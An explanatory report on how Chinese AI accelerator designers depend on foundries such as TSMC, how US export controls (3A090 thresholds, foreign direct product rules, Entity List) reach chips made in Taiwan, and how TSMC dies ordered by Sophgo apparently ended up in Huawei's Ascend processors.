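# Chinese AI chip designers, Taiwanese foundries and semiconductor export controls

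## What does a Chinese chip designer need from a foundry?

An accelerator is a processor built for the calculations behind artificial intelligence. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the best-known seller is the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Chip factories are called fabs, and a designer that owns none, like Nvidia, is called "fabless". Most Chinese accelerator designers are also fabless, so they need a foundry, and TSMC has the best fabs.

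The United States has spent years trying to stop Chinese chip designers from using those factories. Its October 2022 controls banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted Chinese designers' use of foreign fabs, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Where a rule requires an export license, the seller must get BIS's permission before shipping, and BIS may refuse. The requirement can apply to a foundry in Taiwan because its fabs use American technology. The controls have not always worked. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found dies made by TSMC.

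### From layout to server

Before a chip can be made, engineers describe its circuits in code, and specialized software turns the code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. The layout must follow the rules of one foundry's manufacturing process, so a layout drawn for TSMC will not work on another company's production line. Even if another foundry has room, a designer that loses its foundry must spend time redrawing much of the chip and checking it all again, and must pay for new masks, the stencils a lithography machine uses to print the pattern.

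The foundry prints the pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across, and builds up the circuits layer by layer over several months. The finished wafer carries many copies of the chip, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. Accelerator dies are large. The largest die a lithography machine can print is about 850 square millimeters, and a wafer holds only about sixty of that size.

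Size matters because of defects. If flaws fall at random across the wafer, with an average density $D$, then a die of area $A$ escapes them all with probability

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $Y$ is the yield, the share of dies that work. Each of the two main dies in the Ascend 910C covers about 665 square millimeters. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei went down to two dies of about 400. Take a density of 0.2 flaws per square centimeter, a number chosen only for illustration: the bigger die would come out whole 26 percent of the time and the smaller one 45 percent, and the same wafer would give 1.7 times as much working silicon. (Real designers do somewhat better, because they can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.) Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for Huawei's smaller dies, since many of the 910C's came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's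 leading foundry, whose process is less mature.

A die must be packaged before it can be used. In an accelerator, the logic die does the arithmetic. It sits beside stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and pass it to the logic die. Connecting memory and logic takes thousands of fine wires, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the packager mounts both on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains only wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell package joins two logic dies to eight HBM stacks in this way.

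Huawei's product line shows how a lack of HBM limits a chip. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory, and it moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has the same logic die with faster memory and moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing the user's prompt, because that stage of running an AI model needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched. The chip performs poorly when generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's stored numbers repeatedly.

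SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. TSMC offers packaging alongside wafers and masks, and its process for joining logic to HBM is called CoWoS. Separate firms, known as OSATs (outsourced assembly and test), also package chips. The largest is Taiwan's ASE. The Chinese OSAT JCET showed a package for a recent generation of HBM at a trade fair in 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that JCET lacks the capacity to manufacture it.

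The last step is building the chips into servers. Nvidia typically delivers its data-center products as modules or whole racks. Many of its direct customers are server makers and distributors, who sell to the companies that run the data centers. Huawei builds complete systems itself. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend accelerators across 16 racks, which is one way to make up for weaker chips.

Before an accelerator reaches a data center, it may pass through a designer, a foundry, a memory maker, a packager and a server builder, in several countries. The foundry knows the chip's layout and the customer who placed the order, but it may never see the finished product.

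### The Chinese designers

CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) ranks Huawei first among Chinese AI chip designers, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Several start-ups behind them ship modest numbers of chips.

| Designer | Background | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon | Huawei's chip design arm | Specialized accelerators (Ascend) |
| Cambricon | Independent company | Specialized accelerators |
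| T-Head | Owned by Alibaba | Specialized accelerators |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu's chip company | Specialized accelerators (Kunlun) |
| Enflame | Shanghai start-up | Specialized accelerators for data centers |
| Biren | Shanghai start-up | GPUs |
| Moore Threads | Start-up, founded in 2020 | GPUs |
| MetaX | Shanghai start-up | GPUs |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Shanghai start-up | GPUs |

GPUs began as chips for drawing video game graphics. They run many simple calculations at once, which also suits AI, and programmers can adapt them to other work. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) gives up some of that flexibility to do a narrower job more efficiently. China's technology giants lean toward ASICs, according to *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026). The distinction is not sharp, and the trade press often ignores it. For example, *China GPU race, Part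 2* (Li, 2026) counts Enflame among the GPU challengers. The label hardly matters for export controls, because the US category for advanced AI chips is based on performance.

### What a finer process buys

Foundries sell manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometers. The names once referred to a physical length on the chip but, as Silicon Canals points out, they no longer do, so one company's "7-nanometer" process may not match another's. The number of transistors per square millimeter is a better way to compare processes.

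According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, reaches 113 million transistors per square millimeter, and TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, reaches 224 million. The Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimeters of logic. At full density, that area would hold about 90 billion transistors on SMIC's process and 180 billion on TSMC's, and a designer can use the extra transistors for more arithmetic units.

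The other gain is in power. Each time a transistor switches, it charges and discharges a tiny capacitance, and the power this takes is roughly

$$P \approx \alpha C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance, $V$ the voltage, $f$ the clock speed and $\alpha$ the fraction of transistors that switch in each cycle. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance. They can often run at a lower voltage as well, and since voltage enters as a square, a cut of 10 percent saves 19 percent of the power. The designer can take the saving as a cooler chip or spend it on a faster clock. An accelerator runs at full load for months, next to thousands of others, and heat often limits how hard it can work.

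That is why most leading AI chips use a 7-nanometer or finer process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A designer could design an accelerator for an older node, but it would need far more silicon and electricity for the same work, and its buyers would be competing with companies that run Nvidia's chips.

### Who can make them

TSMC took 75 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by the count of Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6 percent and SMIC 5. A second research firm, TrendForce, put TSMC at 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which is within a point of Counterpoint's number for the same months. (Much lower figures also circulate. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects 44 percent for the year, but of a wider market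 that also counts companies making their own chips.)

The 75 percent covers every kind of contract chipmaking, down to cheap parts for cars and washing machines, so it understates TSMC's position in accelerators. Processes of 7 nanometers and finer brought in 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to company results reported by 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. That comes to nearly 60 percent of the whole foundry market. Among the other foundries in Counterpoint's table, only Samsung and SMIC offer such processes. Even if all of their revenue came from advanced wafers, TSMC would still hold more than four-fifths of advanced contract manufacturing, and its true share must be higher because that assumption is certainly too generous to them.

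Samsung and Intel also have the technology, and both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were Samsung's own phone processor and Intel's own PC processor. Making chips in volume for outside customers is a different business, and Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* finds no other foundry with competitive volume at TSMC's advanced nodes. Samsung is still struggling with yield at 2 nanometers. A Chinese designer that moved to Samsung would also still be subject to US law. In November 2026, Samsung and TSMC both reportedly suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after BIS changed its rules.

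Export controls on AI chips are feasible largely because chip production is so concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can perform some of the steps in making them.

SMIC is the only advanced foundry that wants Chinese AI business and has no reason to seek US approval for it. It makes 7-nanometer-class chips without the most modern lithography machines, which lowers its yield and throughput, and CEIAS estimates that Chinese logic manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC. SMIC also produces fewer wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026.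 According to Zeng, TSMC is targeting 165,000 a month for its 3-nanometer process alone. Those wafers also have about twice as many transistors per square millimeter as SMIC's.

### Wafers are scarcer than designs

China has no shortage of accelerator designs. When the Chinese AI company SenseTime released a new model on November 17, 2026, more than ten domestic chipmakers had already adapted their hardware to run it, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) describes how AI model developers have started to design their own chips. Money has been available too. In August, the chip designer Enflame was planning to raise US$893 million on the Shanghai stock exchange.

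All these companies need wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, for example, was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, the wafers would have to come from SMIC, where Huawei wants the same production lines for its Ascend chips and its phones. To give Cambricon more, SMIC would have to shift capacity from another important customer.

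Huawei's roadmap may reflect the same problem. Unusually for a chip company, Huawei announced a chip for 2026 that was less powerful on paper than the one it was already selling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that manufacturing limits may be the reason, and the Ascend 950's smaller dies are consistent with that.

SemiAnalysis disagreed, expecting SMIC to stop being Huawei's bottleneck by the end of 2025 because the Ascend line would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. It expected HBM to run short instead. Epoch AI also identified HBM as the main limit on Huawei in a 2026 analysis. Both may well be right about Huawei, SMIC's most important AI customer, while smaller designers still go without wafers.

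A chip's performance also depends on its design. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic throughput of the Ascend 950, partly because it has about twice the logic area and denser transistors. Epoch AI also lists clock speed, power limits and the design of the arithmetic units as causes. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* ranks it as the second bottleneck, after manufacturing, because the programs that run on Chinese chips are buggy and poorly documented. Still, wafers matter more to a chip company than a brilliant design, because it can sell many middling accelerators if it has enough wafers but can't sell any without them.

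A Chinese designer has good reason to want TSMC over SMIC, because TSMC can offer denser chips, better yield and far more wafers. The designer still has to find HBM and a packager willing to attach it. Some Chinese AI chip designers were using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cites a person with direct knowledge. Biren says it had already left TSMC. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the company now buys both its manufacturing and its packaging inside China.

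## When does US law apply to a chip made in Taiwan?

US export law can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese designer and ships to China, even if the chip never enters the United States. It applies through what the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the foreign direct product rules. These rules cover foreign-made goods if certain American technology or software was used to make them or the factory that produced them.

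The half of the test about factories matters most for TSMC. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign chip qualifies if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a product of listed American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine is enough, even one that a foreign company built abroad from American technology. TSMC's fabs use American technology, so its advanced chips meet this half of the test.

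Each rule also has a second condition, which depends on who the customer is or where the chip is going. Without it, US law would cover practically everything TSMC makes. A chip that meets both conditions is subject to US law, but the foundry does not necessarily need a license to ship it.

### Cutting off Huawei

Huawei was already on the Entity List when BIS used this power to cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The Entity List names foreign companies that may not receive specified goods without a license, but it applies only to goods under US law, and a chip from Taiwan often wasn't. BIS changed that with a rule that took effect on August 17, 2020. Since then, a foreign product has come under US law if it passes the technology test and the seller knows either that Huawei is the buyer, a middleman or the end user, or that the product will go into equipment that Huawei makes or orders.

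The Entity List foreign-produced direct product rule does not depend on how powerful the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List*, a set of questions and answers for companies, explains that the rule covers unfinished wafers as well as finished ones. A foundry that sells wafers to another chip company needs a license if it knows that Huawei is a party to the deal for the finished chip. If a supplier knows that some of its parts will end up with Huawei but not which ones, it has to ask its customer, and if the customer won't say, it needs a license for all of them.

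By default, BIS refuses license applications to supply Huawei, except for goods that can only support telecoms equipment below the 5G level, which it considers case by case.

The 2020 rule did not affect most other Chinese designers. A company that BIS had not listed could order the most powerful accelerator TSMC could make.

### From the customer to the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips, under a new category called 3A090. It also widened the range of foreign-made goods that 28 listed Chinese entities could not receive without a license. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule extended the 3A090 controls to chips made abroad. A chip made by TSMC now came under US law if it passed the technology test, met the 3A090 thresholds, and was, to TSMC's knowledge, going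 to China.

At first, 3A090 covered only chips that had both high computing power and a fast connection to other chips. A designer could avoid the control by slowing the connection and keeping the computing power, and a buyer could get around it by using a larger number of smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips outside the control could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside it. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17 of that year, rewrote the thresholds. The revision dropped connection speed, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, and added a measure called performance density.

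The thresholds use two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's computing power:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the step that makes up most AI calculation. The 2 is there because chip companies count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the datasheet times the number of bits in each input. In an example from the text of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. BIS ignores the faster speed that chip companies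 like to advertise, which the chip reaches only when many of the numbers are zeros.

The second number is performance density:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

The area is the total for all the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at about 16 nanometers and below. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

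| Category | TPP | Performance density | What a data-center chip needed to go to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |

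BIS made allowances for consumer products such as gaming cards. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is outside these two categories if its TPP is below 4,800, and at 4,800 or more it can go to China after the same 25-day notice. (A third category, 3A090.c, now covers HBM.)

### A chip above the line and a chip below it

Suppose that a Chinese designer plans a data-center accelerator with a single die of 600 square millimeters, which performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is

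$$320 \times 16 = 5{,}120$$

That is more than 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a whatever its size, and TSMC needs a license to send it to China.

If the designer divided the same silicon among three smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,707 on 200 square millimeters, for a density of 8.5. Both figures are over the limits in the second row of the table, so all three chips would need licenses too. With four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,280. Density does not matter below a TPP of 1,600, so none of the four would be in 3A090. The 2023 revision made it more awkward to avoid the limits with many small chips, because the buyer needs more packages and more wiring between them, but the workaround is still possible.

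Now suppose the designer slows the accelerator to 140 trillion operations a second and spreads it over a die of 750 square millimeters:

$$\text{TPP} = 140 \times 16 = 2{,}240 \qquad \text{performance density} = \frac{2{,}240}{750} \approx 2.99$$

The chip's TPP is too low for the first and third rows of the table, and its density is too low for the second and fourth, so TSMC can make it for a Chinese customer without a license under 3A090. If the designer had fitted the same computing power onto 350 square millimeters, the density would have been 6.4, and the chip would have been in the same category as the one with a TPP of 5,120.

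The legal chip is expensive to make because it needs almost three times as much silicon as the original for the same amount of computing, and its yield will be lower. The cost rises for more powerful chips. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800 stays out of both categories only if its density is below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimeters of logic. The designer would have to put four of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print into one package.

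Still, a designer willing to accept a weaker chip can legally weaken its design to keep using TSMC. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process in November 2026. Unless BIS had licensed their chips, the simplest explanation is that the chips were below the export-control threshold, or that TSMC had reason to think so.

A chip below the threshold can still need a license if the foundry knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few family houses.

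The rules also cover the layout that a Chinese designer sends to the foundry. If the designer uses listed American software to develop the technology for producing a powerful chip classified under 3A090, it may need a license from BIS to send that technology to a foreign foundry, even before the foundry has made anything.

### Biren and Moore Threads

Foundries need a license to send chips to a company that BIS has put on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation, or to anyone acting on its behalf, even if the company weakens its designs. In October 2023 BIS added Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese GPU start-ups, and their subsidiaries to the list with this designation. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counts 13 entities in all.

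Footnote 4 works much like the Huawei rule. It covers any product that passes the technology test, however slow, if the seller knows that the listed company is involved. A modest graphics chip for Moore Threads needs a license just as a data-center accelerator does, though an unlisted competitor could order the same chip without one. Being listed hurts a designer more than the performance thresholds do, because the designer can't escape the listing by redesigning its chips.

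It is also easier to evade in theory, because BIS has to name each company, whereas 3A090 applies to every Chinese customer, including newly formed companies.

### Headquarters matter more than location

The October 2022 rule covered chips going to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in Singapore order them and take delivery there. By the time BIS revised the rule in 2023, it had credible public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and run data centers outside China.

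BIS responded by extending the license requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might reach China, though it generally presumed approval for buyers there without a Chinese parent. Since November 17, 2023, it has also required a license to supply 3A090 chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The foreign direct product rule applies even if the Chinese-owned company is only an intermediary in the deal.

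In January 2025 the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls on advanced chips to the whole world and folded the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the new system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new parts, but it did not formally repeal the rule. For a time, this left many exporters unsure whether the older headquarters requirement was still in force, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

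On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never suspended the headquarters requirement, which was older than that rule. Two weeks later, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also applies to computers and other products containing advanced computing chips. A seller has to find out who owns a customer, because it can't rely on the customer's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) tells the law firm's clients.

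Chinese companies had reportedly made use of the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI companies bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source guessed that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips, but a single guess is weak evidence. The article describes the purchases as legal. BIS would dispute that, because it says the requirement had always applied. BIS did let genuine data-center operators keep using chips they already had.

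Those were finished chips from companies like Nvidia, but the requirement also applies to foundries. A Chinese designer can't get a 3A090 chip from TSMC by ordering it through an offshore subsidiary. In 2023, though, BIS was still asking the public how to define a company's headquarters and whether sellers could get the information needed to check it.

### The objection that the rules reach too far

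Under these rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a Taiwanese company may sell to a Chinese one. Taiwan has its own export laws, but BIS does not need Taiwan's agreement to apply the US rules. If every country that supplied a few essential machines claimed the same power, a foundry would need permission from half a dozen governments for each sale.

When BIS invited comments on the October 2022 rule, one commenter questioned whether the foreign direct product provisions were legal. BIS replied in a single sentence that they were consistent with the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives it most of its powers. That answers the question under American law, but not whether one country ought to license trade between companies in two others.

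BIS justifies the rules on security grounds, arguing that advanced chips help China to develop nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to improve military decision-making, and that China's policy of fusing its military and civilian industries makes it hard to tell which buyers are harmless. On this view, controlling only American exports would be pointless if a Chinese designer could get an equally good chip from a foundry full of American equipment. The rules therefore attach conditions to American technology wherever it ends up.

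One commenter pointed out that a foreign manufacturer now had to know whether its product would end up with one of dozens of listed companies, in an advanced chip bound for China, or in a Chinese supercomputer. Another predicted that many manufacturers would break the rules out of ignorance or misunderstanding. BIS agreed that it had increased the burden, but said it had kept each rule narrow so that a company could usually tell quickly that most of them didn't apply. It also offered a model certificate for suppliers to pass along the supply chain.

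BIS also received a warning that foreign companies would start designing American technology out of their products to escape the rules. It declined to narrow them, but it promised to watch for signs of this. It also planned to propose the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. (Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so this was never likely to be quick.)

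The rules could eventually become useless if American technology is designed out, as some have warned, because they apply to TSMC only as long as its fabs depend on that technology. So far the foundries seem to be complying, as the reported suspensions of November 2026 suggest. The sovereignty objection may be valid, but it hasn't stopped the rules from working on companies that can't do without American equipment.

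### What the foundry knew

A more immediate weakness was that the rules apply only if the foundry has "knowledge" that the chip is going to China, or that Huawei or another listed company is behind the order. BIS counts awareness that something is very likely as knowledge, so a foundry can't ignore warning signs. But in 2023 BIS expected companies mainly to evaluate information they received in the normal course of business, and much of a foundry's information about a chip comes from its customer.

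BIS takes a chip's total processing performance (TPP) to be the highest figure that the manufacturer advertises in a manual or brochure. This works well for a company like Nvidia, whose customers test its products and complain if the figure is wrong. But a foundry with an order from an obscure designer may have only the brochure that the designer sent. Whether a chip counts as a data center chip also depends on how the designer describes and markets it.

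The foundry may not see the finished product either. TPP is a total for the whole chip, which can contain several dies. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every threshold in 3A090, but four of them in one package make a chip with a TPP of 6,000. If the foundry delivers wafers and another company packages them, the foundry must rely on the customer to say how many dies will go into each chip and whether the package will include HBM.

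BIS was aware of the problem, and its 2023 revision added a warning sign for foundries, known as red flag 19. If a Chinese-owned customer orders a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry should assume that the chip probably needs a license until it establishes otherwise. Transistor count is a sensible measure because a foundry can estimate it from the layout without relying on anyone's word.

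But BIS stressed that red flag 19 applied only if the foundry had knowledge that an order met these criteria. A customer could avoid raising it by not mentioning HBM, or by splitting the transistors among several dies and describing each as a separate product. Even if the foundry chose to ask for more information, the customer could lie. BIS seems to have doubted its test, because in the same document it asked the public for better criteria, based on things that foundries already knew or could easily find out.

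The Huawei rule had the same weakness. A foundry needs a license to make even the simplest chip for Huawei, but only if it knows the chip is for Huawei. A designer with no obvious connection to Huawei could order the chip, describe it as something harmless, and pass the dies on. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that advanced logic chips were controlled and, with limited exceptions, to stop relying on customers' assurances that they weren't. By then, dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo had already been found in Huawei's processors.

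## How did dies made by TSMC end up in Huawei's processors?

The dies reached Huawei through another company's order. TSMC made a die for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and sources told Reuters that it matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Nobody has published evidence of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, and Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei.

### An unlikely middleman

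Sophgo designs chips for particular AI tasks such as video analysis, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. It has close ties to Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies, and Sophgo used a Bitmain email address when it wrote to the US telecoms regulator in 2023, the Taipei Times reported. Bitmain depends on TSMC for the chips in its machines, and heise online thought it would be surprising if Sophgo had been involved, since that would have put Bitmain's supply at risk.

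Sophgo was not yet on the Entity List when it placed the orders, so TSMC could generally sell it any chip outside category 3A090 without a license.

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In October 2024 it notified the American and Taiwanese authorities and stopped shipments to a customer. Within weeks, two people told Reuters that the customer was Sophgo.

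Accounts differ on what prompted TSMC to act. One of Reuters' sources said that TSMC went to the US government after learning of TechInsights' discovery. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC said it had received a suspicious order for something resembling Huawei's processor. Both could be true, because the discovery would have given TSMC a reason to review its customers' past orders. The sequence may affect the size of any fine. BIS is more lenient with companies that report their own violations, but a company can lose that credit if the government has already heard about the problem from someone else.

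In October 2024, The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC replied that it was a law-abiding company with a "robust and comprehensive export system" (Taipei Times, 2024). It told the Financial Times that it was not under investigation at the time. By April 2025 the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, according to a Reuters article carried by Claims Journal (2025).

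The US government acted before the investigation was finished. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were made with a 7-nanometer or finer process and could be used for AI. (Some Chinese AI chip designers were using TSMC's 7-nanometer process two years later, so the order did not end this business permanently.) On January 15, 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies and organizations to the Entity List and published a new rule for foundries.

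### What a teardown can prove

To identify where a die came from, a laboratory removes the packaging, photographs the silicon under a microscope, and strips or slices it to measure the transistors and wires. Each foundry's process has characteristic dimensions, so engineers can compare these measurements with those of chips of known origin. TechInsights traced the main die in the 910B to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometer process meant for high clock speeds. The evidence for this is strong, and TSMC has since acknowledged that a chip it made for a customer may have ended up in a restricted company's product.

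Unlike the dies, the packaging may not have been TSMC's work. It closely followed TSMC's CoWoS process, but TechInsights' analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they were right, TSMC delivered bare silicon, either as whole wafers or as separate dies, and another company attached the memory. TSMC may never have seen the finished product.

A TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, released in 2019, and could legally supply Huawei until the 2020 rule took effect, so Huawei might have kept old stock. Measurements of a die's transistors can show which process was used to make it, but not who ordered it or when it left the factory.

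The connection to Sophgo depends on comparing the dies in Huawei's processors with Sophgo's order. TSMC can do this with great confidence because it needs a customer's layout to make a chip. Outsiders have to take the match on trust, because the public evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and TSMC doesn't name the customer in its annual reports.

If the dies Sophgo ordered do match Huawei's design, that is more incriminating than ordinary diversion. Anyone can use an Nvidia GPU, so a smuggler can buy one from a distributor and resell it without Nvidia or the distributor knowing. A bare accelerator die is useful only in a package built around its connections, with software written for its circuits. A dishonest buyer could divert an honest company's dies, but those dies would not happen to fit Huawei's accelerator. Someone must have arranged the match before TSMC made the first wafer.

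TechInsights' discovery also doesn't show how many 910Bs contained TSMC dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million matching dies. But according to heise online, big Chinese internet companies such as Baidu had reportedly been receiving the 910B since 2022. If so, and if Sophgo's orders did not begin until 2023, the first 910Bs must have used dies from another source. The obvious candidate is SMIC, which Huawei turned to after losing access to TSMC.

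A year later TechInsights examined Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C. In October 2025 it announced that it had found TSMC dies and older high-bandwidth memory in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Several samples are stronger evidence than one, and the finding shows that TSMC's silicon was not limited to a product Huawei was phasing out.

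By then a year had passed since TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Huawei could have been using a stockpile, since finished dies keep well, or it might have found another way to get dies from TSMC. Only evidence that TSMC made the dies after October 2024 would show that the supply had continued.

### Was Sophgo a front company?

In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that Huawei had obtained millions of dies from TSMC "using its front company, Sophgo". According to an earlier report by the committee, Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gave a similar account in July 2026, writing that Huawei had used an "intermediary shell entity" to order potentially millions of chips.

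Sophgo had products of its own, and its website listed research centers in more than ten cities, so it was not a shell that existed only on paper. If the charge is true, "front company" is a better description, because a front can be a real business that hides the true buyer. A working chip designer would also be a better disguise than a paper company, since foundries expect chip designers to order chips.

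Neither politician had published new evidence. Moolenaar based the charge on a SemiAnalysis article. He made at least one mistake, dating the discovery of TSMC dies in both the 910B and the 910C to October 2024, though TechInsights did not announce its 910C teardowns until a year later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been more careful. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) describes Sophgo as one of several companies acting "at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips, but does not accuse it of supplying Huawei. BIS could probably have made that accusation, since it needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to put a company on the Entity List. The investigation of TSMC may explain why it didn't.

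According to TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which submitted them to TSMC as its own. TechSpot attributes this to Reuters, but the Reuters article in Claims Journal mentions only that the dies matched. TechSpot's account is the simplest explanation for why the die fits Huawei's accelerator, but it is still an inference.

Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had obeyed all laws and had never had a business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. The denial might be literally true if a third company acted as an intermediary, supplying the layout and collecting the dies, but Sophgo would still have to explain why it ordered them.

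Somebody at Sophgo probably knew the die was not an ordinary Sophgo product. It is much less clear who arranged the deal, who paid for it, and where the dies changed hands. Bank records, shipping documents and emails could show this, but examining the dies under a microscope will not.

### What could TSMC have noticed?

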